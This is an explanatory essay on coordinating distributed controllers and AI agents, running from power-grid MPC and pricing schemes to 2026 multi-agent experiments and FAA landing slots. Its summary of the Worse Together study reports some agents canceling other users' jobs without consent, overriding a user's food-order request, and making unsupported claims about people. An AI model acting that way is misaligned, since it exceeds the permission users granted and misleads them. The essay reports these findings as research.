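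Venkat, Hiskens and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed MPC Strategies with Application to Power System Automatic Generation Control*, simulated four linked areas of a power grid. Each area's controller adjusted its generators to keep the grid's frequency and the power flows between areas at their planned levels. Demand then rose by 25% in one area and fell by 25% in the next. When the controllers exchanged plans but kept their own objectives, the generator settings in these two areas jumped repeatedly between their upper and lower limits, and the grid became unstable. In the two-controller example, the plans similarly end up alternating between 1 and −0.667 if u must stay between −1 and 1. In the grid simulation, controllers with a joint objective performed 26% worse than a single central controller after one round of exchange and 3.7% worse after five.

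Exchanging plans isn't always harmful. In a simpler grid with two areas, Venkat and colleagues found that the control cost was 18% higher with exchanged plans than with central control, and 189% higher with the standard method of controlling generators.

*Cooperative distributed model predictive control* (Stewart, Venkat and colleagues, 2010) compares all three designs in a simulated chemical plant, where the improvement was larger still. The plant has two reactors and a separator, and it sends part of the separator's output back to the first reactor, so a change in any unit can end up affecting that same unit again.

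| Design | Cost | Excess over central control |
|---|---|---|
| One central controller | 1.76 | – |
| Joint objective, 10 rounds | 1.94 | 10% |
| Joint objective, 1 round | 3.12 | 77% |
| Exchange of plans, own objectives | 4.69 | 166% |
| No exchange | 185 | About 10,400% |

Most of the improvement here came from taking the neighbors' plans into account, which cut the cost by 97% before anyone changed an objective.

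### Why a joint objective keeps the system stable

Stewart and colleagues proved that controllers with a joint objective keep the system stable even if they stop exchanging plans after one round. This matters because a controller often has to act before the plans have settled.

In each round, every controller works out the best change to its own part of the system-wide plan, assuming that the other parts stay the same. The new plan is a weighted average of these proposals. No proposal is worse than the current plan, and because the objective being minimized is convex (bowl-shaped), their average can't be worse either.

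At the next time step, the controllers start from what remains of the old plan and add a zero action at the end. This leaves a plan that costs less than before, because the step they have just completed no longer counts. With x⁺ and u⁺ for the next state and plan, the total cost satisfies

V(x⁺, u⁺) ≤ V(x, u) − Σ ρ_i ℓ_i(x_i, u_i)

where ℓ_i is subsystem i's cost during the completed step. The total therefore keeps falling until the system reaches its target. The formal result is exponential stability, which means that

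|x(k)| ≤ α · |x(0)| · γ^k

for some positive α and some γ between 0 and 1. The distance from the target after k steps, |x(k)|, thus stays below a limit that shrinks by the same factor at every step. When controllers keep their own objectives, there may be no single quantity that falls in every round, so this proof doesn't apply.

The theorem holds for any strength of coupling, but it makes several assumptions:

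- The system is linear, and the controllers have an accurate model of it.
- The controllers can correct any part of the system that would otherwise drift away from its target, and their costs reflect such drift.
- The planning period is long enough to bring every unstable part to zero, and each plan does so.
- The limits on one controller's actions don't depend on what another controller does.

Stewart and colleagues extend the result to controllers that have to estimate the system's state from measurements. Pannocchia describes a version for nonlinear systems, where averaging the proposals can raise the cost. When it does, the controllers drop the least effective proposal and try again.

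The last assumption fails when controllers share capacity. Suppose regions A and C each have ten flights to reroute through B, which has room for 12. Holding a flight adds 8 minutes of delay in A and 20 in C, and A plans to send ten flights while C plans to send two. If only A changes its plan and holds a flight, the total delay rises by 8 minutes. C can't send another flight because B is full. Giving eight of A's places to C would save 96 minutes, but neither controller can make that change alone. According to Stewart and colleagues, the system remains stable in such cases but may never reach the best plan. Their remedy is to let each controller plan both controllers' use of the shared capacity.

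### Prices as messages

A price for the shared capacity is another solution. The method is called dual decomposition, and it applies to problems of the form

minimize Σ f_i(x_i), subject to Σ x_i ≤ b

For the flights, f_i(x_i) is region i's cost when it sends x_i flights, and b is B's spare capacity. B or a coordinator announces a price, λ, for each flight. Every region adds this price to its own objective and replies with the number of flights that minimizes

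f_i(x_i) + λ·x_i

B then updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + t·(Σ x_i − b))

The price rises when the regions ask for more capacity than B has and falls when they ask for less, but never drops below zero. The step size, t, controls how quickly the price changes. Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University give this rule and interpret it as a price. Boyd, in a Stanford course, applies the rule to traffic that uses several links in a network and adds up the prices along each route. A flight that crossed two busy regions would similarly face the sum of their prices.

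Suppose that by holding h flights, A loses h² minutes and C loses 3h² minutes, because each further delay disrupts more connections. At a price of λ, A then replies with 10 − λ/2 flights and C with 10 − λ/6. With t = 1, the exchange goes as follows.

| Price (minutes per flight) | A sends | C sends | Total (limit 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 8 | 6 | 8.67 | 14.67 |
| 10.67 | 4.67 | 8.22 | 12.89 |
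| 11.56 | 4.22 | 8.07 | 12.30 |
| 12 (final) | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The final plan causes 48 minutes of delay, compared with 64 if each region held four flights. A and C didn't have to disclose their delay figures, and B didn't have to disclose its traffic.

Prices can also correct the two-controller example. Each controller now plans its own action and the action it wants from its neighbor. It pays a price for what it requests and earns a price for what it offers. At a price of zero, each offers nothing and requests 0.5 from the other. With t = 0.4, the excess demand raises the price to 0.2, and each then offers 0.3 and requests 0.325. In the next round, each offers 0.315, which is almost exactly the joint optimum.

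### Conditions for prices and their cost in messages

The method works only if each additional held flight costs A more than the last. If each one costs a constant 8 minutes, as in the original two-region example, A sends all ten flights at any price below 8 and holds all ten at any price above 8. No price would lead A to choose four. *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (2013) suggests a related method for such cases, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which adds a squared penalty for violating the shared constraint.

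The step size t also has to suit how the regions respond to prices. At t = 3, the price in the example ends up alternating between 6 and 18, and the regions ask for 16 places in one round and 8 in the next. Choosing t well requires knowing how strongly the regions together respond to a price. In *Improving Fast Dual Ascent for MPC*, Giselsson (2013) lists the need to calculate the best step size centrally among the method's two main weaknesses, and offers a way for the controllers to choose it without a center.

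The other weakness is that the price often settles slowly. With the classical method, the guaranteed error after k rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/k. *A distributed accelerated gradient algorithm for distributed model predictive control* (2013), which deals with a hydropower valley, uses faster updates that improve this to 1/k². Cutting the guaranteed error to a hundredth of its initial size would then take about 10 rounds instead of 100. In *Stability and Robustness of Distributed Suboptimal Model Predictive Control*, Belgioioso, Liao-McPherson and colleagues (2022) still describe the number of rounds as a major drawback of distributed methods, for both computing time and energy use in wireless systems.

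Stopping early is riskier with prices than with a joint objective. In the table above, every total before the final one exceeds B's limit. *Parallel and distributed optimization methods for estimation and control in networks* (2013) calls this a major issue for control, where the shared constraints often describe how the system behaves, so the system can't follow a plan that violates them. Necoara and Nedelcu (2013), in *Rate analysis of inexact dual first order methods*, address this with a version of the price method that respects the limits, keeps the system stable and lets designers calculate the number of rounds in advance.

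The practical number of rounds depends on the system. Five 3-minute rounds would be acceptable for flights that take an hour to reach B, but the controllers in the four-area power grid replanned every second.

### Why separate owners might refuse

Venkat and colleagues present the joint objective as an attractive option when different organizations own the subsystems, because each organization keeps its own controller. They argue that central control would require impractical amounts of information sharing. But a controller can't optimize its neighbors' objectives without a model of those objectives. Pannocchia describes a version in which a controller needs to consider only the subsystems that its own actions directly affect, but even then A would need B's traffic and delay figures.

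Even owners who share this information have a reason to break the agreement. In the two-controller example, both do better under the joint objective than at the selfish equilibrium. But if one keeps to the joint plan of 0.316, the other can reduce its cost from 0.053 to 0.045 by returning to its own objective. This raises the cost of the controller that kept to the plan to 0.087.

The joint plan may also make one owner worse off from the start. A's owner, whose flights have to wait on days when B is busy, would probably want something in return. The owners also have to agree on the weights, because if B's delay has a low enough weight, the joint plan is to send all ten flights. The stability theorem holds for any positive weights, so the owners can't use it to choose them.

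Prices let each owner keep its objective, but they have to be enforced. If A isn't actually charged a price of 12 minutes per flight, it does best by ignoring the price. *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* and the related *A Faithful Distributed Implementation of Dual Decomposition and Average Consensus Algorithms* (2013) propose taxes based on how much each agent's presence changes the cost to the group, an idea close to the difference reward. An agent then has good reason to follow the procedure if the others do, but not necessarily otherwise.

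Owners can also accept limits on their plans without sharing an objective. In one design that Pannocchia mentions, controllers keep their own objectives but use repeated exchanges to ensure that a system-wide cost function decreases at each decision. Venkat and colleagues describe another, in which a controller may not move far from the plan its neighbors expect. This limit makes the announced plan a commitment and can prevent the wide swings in the two-controller example. Venkat and colleagues criticize the rule as conservative and note that its stability proof requires at least ten agents.

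### How a 2026 draft classifies these conflicts

AI agents that manage communications networks face the same problem. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) sorts conflicts between such agents into five types. It is an individual draft, dated June 10, on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it has no formal standing as a standard.

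| Type of conflict | Example | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | One agent limits a cell's data rate to below 5 megabits per second while another requires more than 8 | Refuse a request, return it to its owner or apply a priority rule |
| Soft contradiction | A minimum bandwidth and a maximum cost, which may or may not be compatible | Balance the goals, negotiate or set prices |
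| Action and ordering | Two agents change the same device, and the result depends on which goes first | Put the actions in order |
| Impact-level | One agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and a power-saving feature elsewhere cancels the benefit | Simulate the actions together beforehand, or assess their impact afterward |
| Intent versus non-intent | An agent's plan conflicts with a fixed policy or manual setting | Restate the policy as a goal, or apply a rule of precedence |

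By these definitions, the competition between A and C for B's 12 places is a soft contradiction over a limited resource. The thunderstorm reroute and the two-controller example are closer to impact-level conflicts, because each agent acts on its own subsystem and the effects interfere later. Janz and colleagues consider this type the most difficult because the conflict occurs in the running system rather than in any written specification.

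They give more importance to whether a conflict, of any of the five types, is visible in the agents' plans or emerges only when the system tries to carry them all out. Soft and impact-level conflicts tend to emerge late. In one of their examples, four control functions respond to an increase in one service's network capacity. A radio function takes capacity from a neighboring service within a fraction of a second, and admission control is already letting in more users, but the function that adjusts data routes needs seconds or minutes to catch up. In the meantime, the neighboring service misses its response-time target, even though each function acts correctly by its own standards.

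The draft's suggested remedies include both methods described above. A joint objective is a form of what the draft calls utility reconciliation, and it warns that the rule for combining goals can hide operational choices, as the weights for A and B would. It recommends markets when agents with private valuations compete for resources, but not for disputes about what the goals should be. It adds, citing a preprint, that prices may never settle when services depend on one another in complex ways. *Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination*, a related presentation by Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026), proposes starting with arbitration, utility reconciliation, negotiation and fixed rules, and adding markets and simulation later.

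Janz and colleagues also criticize a separate proposal for AI network agents because it defines an interface for messages between agents but barely covers conflicts between two agents that both act. A channel for exchanging plans would not be enough for the two controllers either. Their first plans, 0.667 each, don't contradict each other, and each is within its sender's authority. It takes a calculation that combines the plans to detect that both controllers would miss their target of 1 by one unit.

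## What receivers do with a message

A notice reduces delay only if its receiver uses it. In the two-region example, giving notice beats holding back only if B acts on nearly four in five notices. Messages can also fail because too many receivers act on them. If B announces that it has spare room, several neighbors may each send enough flights to fill it. In 2026 experiments with AI agents, some messages failed because receivers didn't use them and others because too many did.

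### Separate agents for separate users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving people who draw on the same limited resource. In the first, a single coordinator agent received everyone's requests. In the second, each person had a separate agent, and these agents formed a team. Only some teams could exchange messages. The study covered five models and 77 scenarios in four environments, though not every model ran in every environment.

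The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in teams that could exchange messages. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible value. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up that slot also got a new one. The last row shows how often the group's order or booking met one user's particular request.

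| Environment | What the users share | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | An overnight budget for running an AI model | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | Time on one or two machines that test code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Group bookings | A food order or a place to stay | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

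In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers left jobs to run overnight, and the budget covered only some of the jobs. In one scenario, the jobs needed nearly three times the budget. Teams that couldn't exchange messages reached only 7% of the best result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, so messages helped a great deal, but a large gap remained. Lower scores in larger teams were associated with late starts and especially with money spent on jobs that never finished. If every agent starts its own jobs, the budget can run out before most of the jobs finish.

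The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, which is consistent with diffusion of responsibility. GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a high total score may not reflect the burden on a user whose job was canceled.

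Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. This raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points, both when the lead alone controlled the jobs and when it only gave advice. Teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when instructed to rank jobs strictly by value. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the lead was warned against equal shares.

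### Messages that miss the decision

The group bookings show most clearly how a receiver can fail to use a message. In one scenario, four colleagues share a food order with a limit of $92. One of them has celiac disease and wants only two inexpensive gluten-free side dishes, so that the others can eat properly. With those dishes, the order comes to $91.90. If another agent adds the expensive gluten-free meal he declined, less money is left for everyone else.

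Across four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed runs. But the request was in that agent's context, the text a model works from when choosing its next step, in only 47% to 67% of them. The agent honored the request in its final order 56% to 68% of the time when the request was in context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it wasn't.

The gap arises because the platform waits until an agent is idle before delivering a message as a new turn. An agent that is busy placing an order can therefore complete it before the message arrives, and the sender gets no sign that anything went wrong.

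If B's software dealt with notices in the same way, and B acted on every notice that reached it in time, rerouting ten flights with notice in the two-region example would cause an expected 92 minutes of delay at 67% and 106 minutes at 47%. Both are worse than the 84 minutes A can guarantee by holding eight flights. These percentages describe food orders and holiday bookings on one platform, so they can't be used to estimate how often a traffic system would miss a notice, but they do show that a sender can learn little from a high delivery rate.

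Paliskara and colleagues tested several remedies by repeating runs that had failed. The table gives the percentage of repeated runs that honored the request.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The platform blocks the order while its sender has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes beside each person's items and approval from each person's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

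Nearly half of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when rerun without any change, so luck matters a lot and the other rows should be compared with the first. Putting one agent in charge of the order made almost no difference, presumably because that agent could miss messages too. The block on unread messages helped much more. The further gain in the last row is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

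Written rules were less reliable, because an agent can ignore them but can't place an order that the platform refuses. The researchers gave agents house rules against ordering too early and against changing another person's items without permission. In new runs, the rules raised the share of honored requests from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, still well below the coordinator's 88% and 75%. Even with the rules in context, at least one agent made a change that went against the request in 73% of Opus 5 runs and 58% of Sonnet 5 runs.

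Region B could use a similar block to keep its software from fixing the next hour's plan while a notice about that hour was unread. The block would need a cutoff time, because a steady stream of new messages could otherwise delay the plan indefinitely. B could also send A an acknowledgment, and A could hold eight flights if it didn't receive one.

An agent can read a message and still make a bad decision. In about a third or more of the completed runs, agents didn't honor the request even though it was in their context. In over half of the Claude teams' runs, agents also made unsupported claims about people, an honesty problem that no delivery check can solve.

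### Facts that arrive but go unused

Messages were less useful in the clinic. Urgent patients phone a clinic that has no free appointments, so an agent has to move a routine visit to make room. A separate agent handles each caller, 17 to 52 in all, and in half of the scenarios the facts that make a case urgent arrive over several calls.

In one of these, a man on the blood thinner warfarin phones to postpone next week's blood test. More than an hour later, his daughter phones another agent about her inhaler and mentions that her father has just started an antibiotic. Neither call sounds urgent on its own, but the clinic advises that a patient who starts an interacting medicine needs a blood test the same day.

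With four of the five models, teams without messages did at least as well as talking teams. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded 81.0% of the time and talking teams 69.5%, counting only the runs that both completed. With GPT-5.6-terra, talking teams were about three points ahead. One likely reason silent teams did well is that every agent could read and write notes on a patient's record. An agent sees these notes when it opens the record to make a decision, whereas a message may arrive too early, too late or while the agent is doing something else. The silent teams ran each scenario only 5 times, compared with 20 for most talking teams, so the differences between individual scenarios are less certain than the averages.

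Missing facts don't explain most of the Opus 5 teams' failures. In the scenarios with scattered facts, some agent had all the relevant information by the end of the run for 80% of the patients whom the team failed to book in time. For 57%, the agent that last dealt with the patient had all of it. These agents often booked a visit for a later day instead of moving a routine one. Missing information was a bigger obstacle for the Sonnet 5 teams, in which a single agent ever had all the facts for only 47% of the missed patients.

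The best remedy was a set of three instructions. Agents had to book urgent patients for the same day instead of offering an alternative, act on anything they heard about a patient themselves, and make the booking before doing anything else, including sending messages. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both improved rates are higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator didn't receive the instructions. For Opus 5, the same-day booking rule seems to account for most of the gain, because every set of instructions that included it scored between 93.8% and 95.4%.

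The second instruction matters for any system that passes on warnings. Under it, the agent that hears about the antibiotic opens the father's record and books the test itself instead of only writing to the father's agent. The test is then booked even if the other agent never reads the message. Region A can't do this for B because it has no authority over B's traffic, but it can hold back some of its own flights.

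The study has several limits. The coordinator had every request in one context, so it differed from the teams in what it knew as well as in how many agents did the work. The researchers chose clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time, which may favor the coordinator. They used Claude models to judge consent and unsupported claims and didn't check those judgments against people's, but the main scores came directly from records of what the agents did. A team lead or a platform check also requires someone who controls the whole environment, and separately owned systems may have no such person.

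### One round of messages or several

Even if every agent reads every message, a single exchange may not be enough. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested AI agents on a standard computer science problem called the dining philosophers. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, no forks remain and nobody can eat, a standstill called a deadlock.

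Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, deadlocked in 90% of runs when they acted at the same time without messages. When each sent one message to the others just before acting, the rate fell to 86.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. With three rounds of messages before each action, none of 20 runs ended in deadlock.

In one round of messages, the agents can discover that they all plan to take the same fork, but they need at least one reply to agree on who will do something else. A single notice from A has the same weakness if another region is planning at the same moment, because neither can revise its plan in light of the other's.

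A rule can replace the discussion. Hasan and BusiReddyGari numbered the agents and had the even-numbered ones reach for the right fork first and the odd-numbered ones for the left, which also removed every deadlock, without any messages. Both results come from one model, and deadlock rates varied widely between models. Without messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, which was not clearly different from the 13% for agents that acted at random.

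### When everyone acts on the same numbers

The philosophers deadlock because they all do the same thing. AI agents built on the same model are especially prone to acting alike when they receive the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied this behavior with 16 agents that each had one job to submit to either of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. A server that received too many requests chose among them at random, and the rejected agents could try again in the next round.

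The researchers showed some groups how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, all 12 of these groups did the same thing. All 16 agents chose server A, which took six jobs. The ten rejected agents saw that server B had been idle and all switched to it, but only two succeeded there. The remaining eight then went back to server A. In groups that didn't see the counts, rejected agents mostly tried server A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

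The same counts helped when conditions changed. In another test, server A was down for two rounds and then recovered, but its official status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as down. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 74.0% of their deadlines when they couldn't see the request counts and 19.8% when they could. In nine of the 12 groups that saw the counts, an agent completed a job on the recovered server early enough for the others to learn of it. In the groups without counts, no agent tried the server after it had recovered. Hiding the counts would prevent the swings between servers but would also leave a working server idle.

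Explaining how the status report could go out of date also helped. In one version of the test, adding 69 words to explain that server A might start out unavailable and recover later reduced the share of deadlines that Luna agents missed from 60.9% to 6.8%. A notice from B could likewise state that its room for flights may return before its next report.

Learning that a server works doesn't settle who should use it. Ezaki and colleagues isolated this step by giving nine remaining agents a record of a successful job on the recovered server, with one round left. If m agents choose server A and b choose server B, the number of jobs completed is

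C(m, b) = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

Sending seven requests to server A and two to server B would complete eight jobs, while sending all nine to server A would complete only six. Four of the five models sent nearly every valid request to server A. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favored server B, the smaller one, and completed 4.88 jobs on average.

No agent gained from this crowding. When the other eight choose server A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there but would certainly succeed on server B. Telling Luna and Haiku agents that nine of them were competing didn't solve the problem, perhaps because they all shared this information too.

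### Different information for each agent

If all nine agents decide independently with the same probability of choosing server A, they can complete at most 7.40 jobs on average, when that probability is about 74%. To get close to that, they need something that makes their choices differ. The researchers tried adding a random number to each agent's instructions without explaining what it was for. The table gives the average number of jobs completed, out of eight.

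| Number in the instructions | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| The same number for all nine agents | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| A different number for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

The second and third rows used the same set of numbers, distributed differently among the groups, and the overall share of requests to server A was nearly the same. But agents with different numbers spread out within each group, whereas agents with a common number tended to move together. In a related test, Sol agents never chose server B if their number was below 0.7 but usually did if it was higher, so they seem to have used the number to divide themselves up.

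This trick doesn't work for every model. Haiku agents all chose server A whatever number they received, and Luna agents hardly changed their behavior. Haiku agents spread out only when given an explicit rule that sent agents with a number below 0.22 to server B and the rest to server A. Sol and Haiku agents followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of eight because the count of agents with numbers below 0.22 varied from group to group.

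Crowding does no damage if the chosen server can handle it. With n jobs left, h rounds to go, and capacities of a and b, the number of jobs lost when every agent chooses server A is

min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, h·a}

For nine jobs and one round, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs, or with a second round to retry, it is zero. Haiku's results matched the formula in every run.

The agents in these experiments couldn't talk to each other, and each worked only on its own job. The models' answers to the same instructions also varied between test dates, so the exact figures may not hold for long.

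### Warning agents about one another

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested whether agents spread out when each considers what the others are likely to do. Every day, 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads. If n of the N drivers choose a road, the trip on it takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip.

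| What every agent received each day, besides its own recent trips | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The same name, with a warning that many drivers might switch to that road | 95 |

After the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road to avoid a rush that didn't happen. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. Hardly any switched, and this continued for 100 rounds.

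The effect depended on the model and its settings. The warning added only 3 to 5 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before answering, trips averaged 70 to 75 minutes with the warning. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without a warning, so more capable reasoning does not reliably prevent crowding.

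Trips were shorter when only some of the agents received the warning. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when every agent received travel times and none received the warning, 65 when five agents received the warning instead of travel times, and 95 when all 20 did. Agents that saw travel times tended to choose the emptier road, and the few that received the warning offset this by tending to choose the other one.

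People handled the same messages well. In twelve groups of 20 people, trips averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced. When five people shared the roads with 15 AI agents, the people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. If some regions used AI optimizers and others used human traffic managers, the same advisory could leave most of the delay with the AI-run regions and their passengers.

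### Old reports and herds

*How Useful is Old Information?* (Mitzenmacher, 2000) analyzes a problem in computer network theory that is closely related to the swings between servers. In its model, jobs choose among a group of servers using a bulletin board of queue lengths that is updated only every T seconds. Joining the shortest queue works very well if the board is always current, but once the board is even slightly out of date, this strategy can be worse than picking a server at random, especially when the servers are busy.

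Suppose 100 servers each finish one job per second on average, and 90 jobs arrive every second. The board shows ten empty servers and doesn't update for a second. All 90 new jobs go to those ten servers, nine to each, while other servers run out of work. Mitzenmacher calls this herd behavior and compares it to a supermarket announcing that "Aisle 7 is now open," after which aisle 7 often has the longest line.

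A better method was to pick two servers at random for each job and send the job to the one with the shorter queue. In the simulations, this worked well over a wide range of update times, often better than picking three. When the information was very old, a purely random choice was best. Comparing only two servers ignores most of the available data, but jobs that arrive together are assigned from different pairs and so go to different servers.

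Varying the age of the information had a similar effect. Waits were much shorter when each job saw the queues as they had been a random time earlier than when every job saw them with the same fixed delay, even though the average delay was equal. As with distinct numbers, agents that would otherwise act alike received different inputs.

Both methods need many servers or many small decisions, so they would be less useful for region A, which may have only one or two neighbors with a route around the storm.

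### When knowing more routes makes trips slower

Information can increase congestion even when it is accurate, current and fully used. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when some drivers discover roads they didn't know about, for instance from a navigation app.

Suppose 40 drivers travel between two towns and know two routes. Each route has a bridge, which takes as many minutes to cross as there are drivers using it, and a highway, which always takes 50 minutes. The bridge comes first on one route and last on the other. With 20 drivers on each route, every trip takes 20 + 50 = 70 minutes. An app then shows the drivers a short link that lets them cross both bridges and skip both highways. Each driver saves time by using the link, whatever the others do, because a bridge never takes more than 40 minutes. Once all 40 use it, every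 trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and a driver who went back to an old route would need 90.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove exactly which networks rule this out. The network must consist of parts joined end to end, and every route through a part must include a stretch of road that no other route through that part uses. In any other network, drivers who learn about more roads end up with longer trips for some travel times. The example fails the condition because drivers could use the link in either direction, which leaves no route with a stretch of its own. The researchers note that few real road networks would meet this condition.

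The theorem compares settled situations, in which no driver can gain by switching routes. The game with two separate roads meets the theorem's condition, so the harm there arose because the agents never reached a settled state. A planner therefore has to consider both that agents may react badly to information and that, in some networks, they may do worse even if everyone reacts sensibly.

Neither result means that less information is always safer. In the bridge example, one particular link causes the trouble, and in the server tests, hiding the request counts led to far more missed deadlines. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Arnott and colleagues in which imperfect information about road capacity could be worse than none. That case is closest to region B's, because its report of free places is out of date as soon as a neighbor starts to use them.

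### Announcing capacity and allocating it

On a quiet day, B announces room for 12 flights, and regions A and C each send 10, so B ends up 8 over its limit. The table gives the resulting delay in minutes, using the figures from the two-region example for both neighbors.

| What A and C do | Detours | Flights held on the ground | Extra delay in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both send all ten without notice | 40 | 0 | 240 | 280 |
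| Both send all ten with notice | 40 | 0 | 96 | 136 |
| Both hold all ten | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| A coin toss decides for each flight | 20 | 100 | 7 | 127 |
| B assigns six places to each | 24 | 80 | 0 | 104 |

Coin tosses spread out the demand, as the random numbers did for the servers, and on average do better than sending everything with notice. They are still worse than an assignment because the number of flights sent to B varies by chance. Sometimes B gets more than 12, and more often it has unused places while flights wait on the ground. The regions also need to know roughly how many flights are competing in order to choose the right odds.

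The announcement was true, and either region alone could have relied on it, but B offered the same 12 places to both. B can prevent the overload by allocating each place to one region and subtracting it from what the others can take. The split doesn't have to be equal, but it determines who waits. If A asks first and gets ten places, B can tell C that only two remain. The total is again 104 minutes, but A bears 20 of them and C bears 84, instead of 52 each.

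Mitzenmacher examined a similar method in which every job that picks a server also adds itself to the count on the bulletin board. The board still counted finished jobs until the next update, but this method beat comparing two random servers when there were many servers and updates were infrequent. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that an AI coordinator could assign jobs this way, updating the remaining capacity after each one. They haven't tested this yet, and they propose comparing it with a simple scheduling program, which might do just as well. The drone directory's version numbers offer weaker protection because they don't reserve airspace for anyone.

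The software-release environment in *Worse Together* gives some evidence on how much an allocation adds. Four agents each had a fix to get into the same release. In the hardest scenario, the fixes needed 130 minutes on a testing machine that was available for 105. Every agent's instructions already stated that not everything would fit and that the most valuable fixes should go in. Even with what amounted to an announcement of limited capacity, the teams reached only 65% of the best result with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5.

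Paliskara and colleagues then gave all the agents an order of priority and added a lead, which began by telling the owner of the last fix to stand down. The scores rose to 95% and 96%. Adding a lead without this guidance made matters worse, with scores of 38% and 44%. Opus 5 agents scored 97% with the order alone and no lead. Sonnet 5 agents reached only 67% with the order, but 95% once the last in line also had to stand down. The researchers ran most of these versions only five times per scenario, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the largest gains came when each agent could tell whether its own fix was included.

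Allocation can waste capacity when regions' needs differ. If C has only two flights and B reserves six places for it, four places stay empty while A holds four flights for a total of 32 minutes. B could request each region's needs before dividing the places, or let reservations lapse at a set time so that others can use them. When A and C have 12 or fewer flights in total, an announcement works just as well as allocation.

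B can track its own free places without seeing its neighbors' traffic, so allocation doesn't require a coordinator for the whole network. But A and C have to stay within their shares, even though each would save 8 minutes in its own region for every extra flight it sent. Allocation also gives them a reason to exaggerate how many flights they have. If B divides its places in proportion to the regions' requests, A can get eight of the 12 instead of six by claiming to have 20 flights.

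## Keeping messages truthful

Region A loses nothing by inflating its request for B's free places, and B cannot check the number. US airlines once had a similar reason to mislead the FAA about landing slots. In the 1990s the FAA and the airlines rewrote the rules so that an airline would no longer lose its slot by reporting honestly.

### Ground delay programs

When bad weather reduces the number of aircraft that can land at an airport, the FAA runs a ground delay program, which holds flights at their origin so that they arrive at the reduced rate and don't have to circle. *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013) gives the example of an airport that normally lands 60 flights an hour but can now land only 30. The FAA replaces 60 one-minute slots with 30 two-minute slots and divides them among the airlines.

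To divide landing slots well, the FAA has to know which flights have mechanical trouble and which airlines plan to cancel. Mike Wambsganss, an analyst who helped develop the new slot rules, explained in 1997 that planners learn of a free slot only if an airline reports it (Schummer and Abizada, 2017, *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems*).

The older allocation method, Grover–Jack, prioritized flights by the earliest times their airlines reported. Suppose a program starts at 10:00 at the airport above, and a flight due at 10:30 needs a 20-minute repair. If the airline doesn't report the repair, the flight is 30th in line and gets a slot at 11:00, and mechanics can finish the repair while it waits. If the airline does report it, the FAA expects the flight at 10:50, so the flight drops to about 50th in line and lands at about 11:40, about 40 minutes later than if the airline had withheld the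 information.

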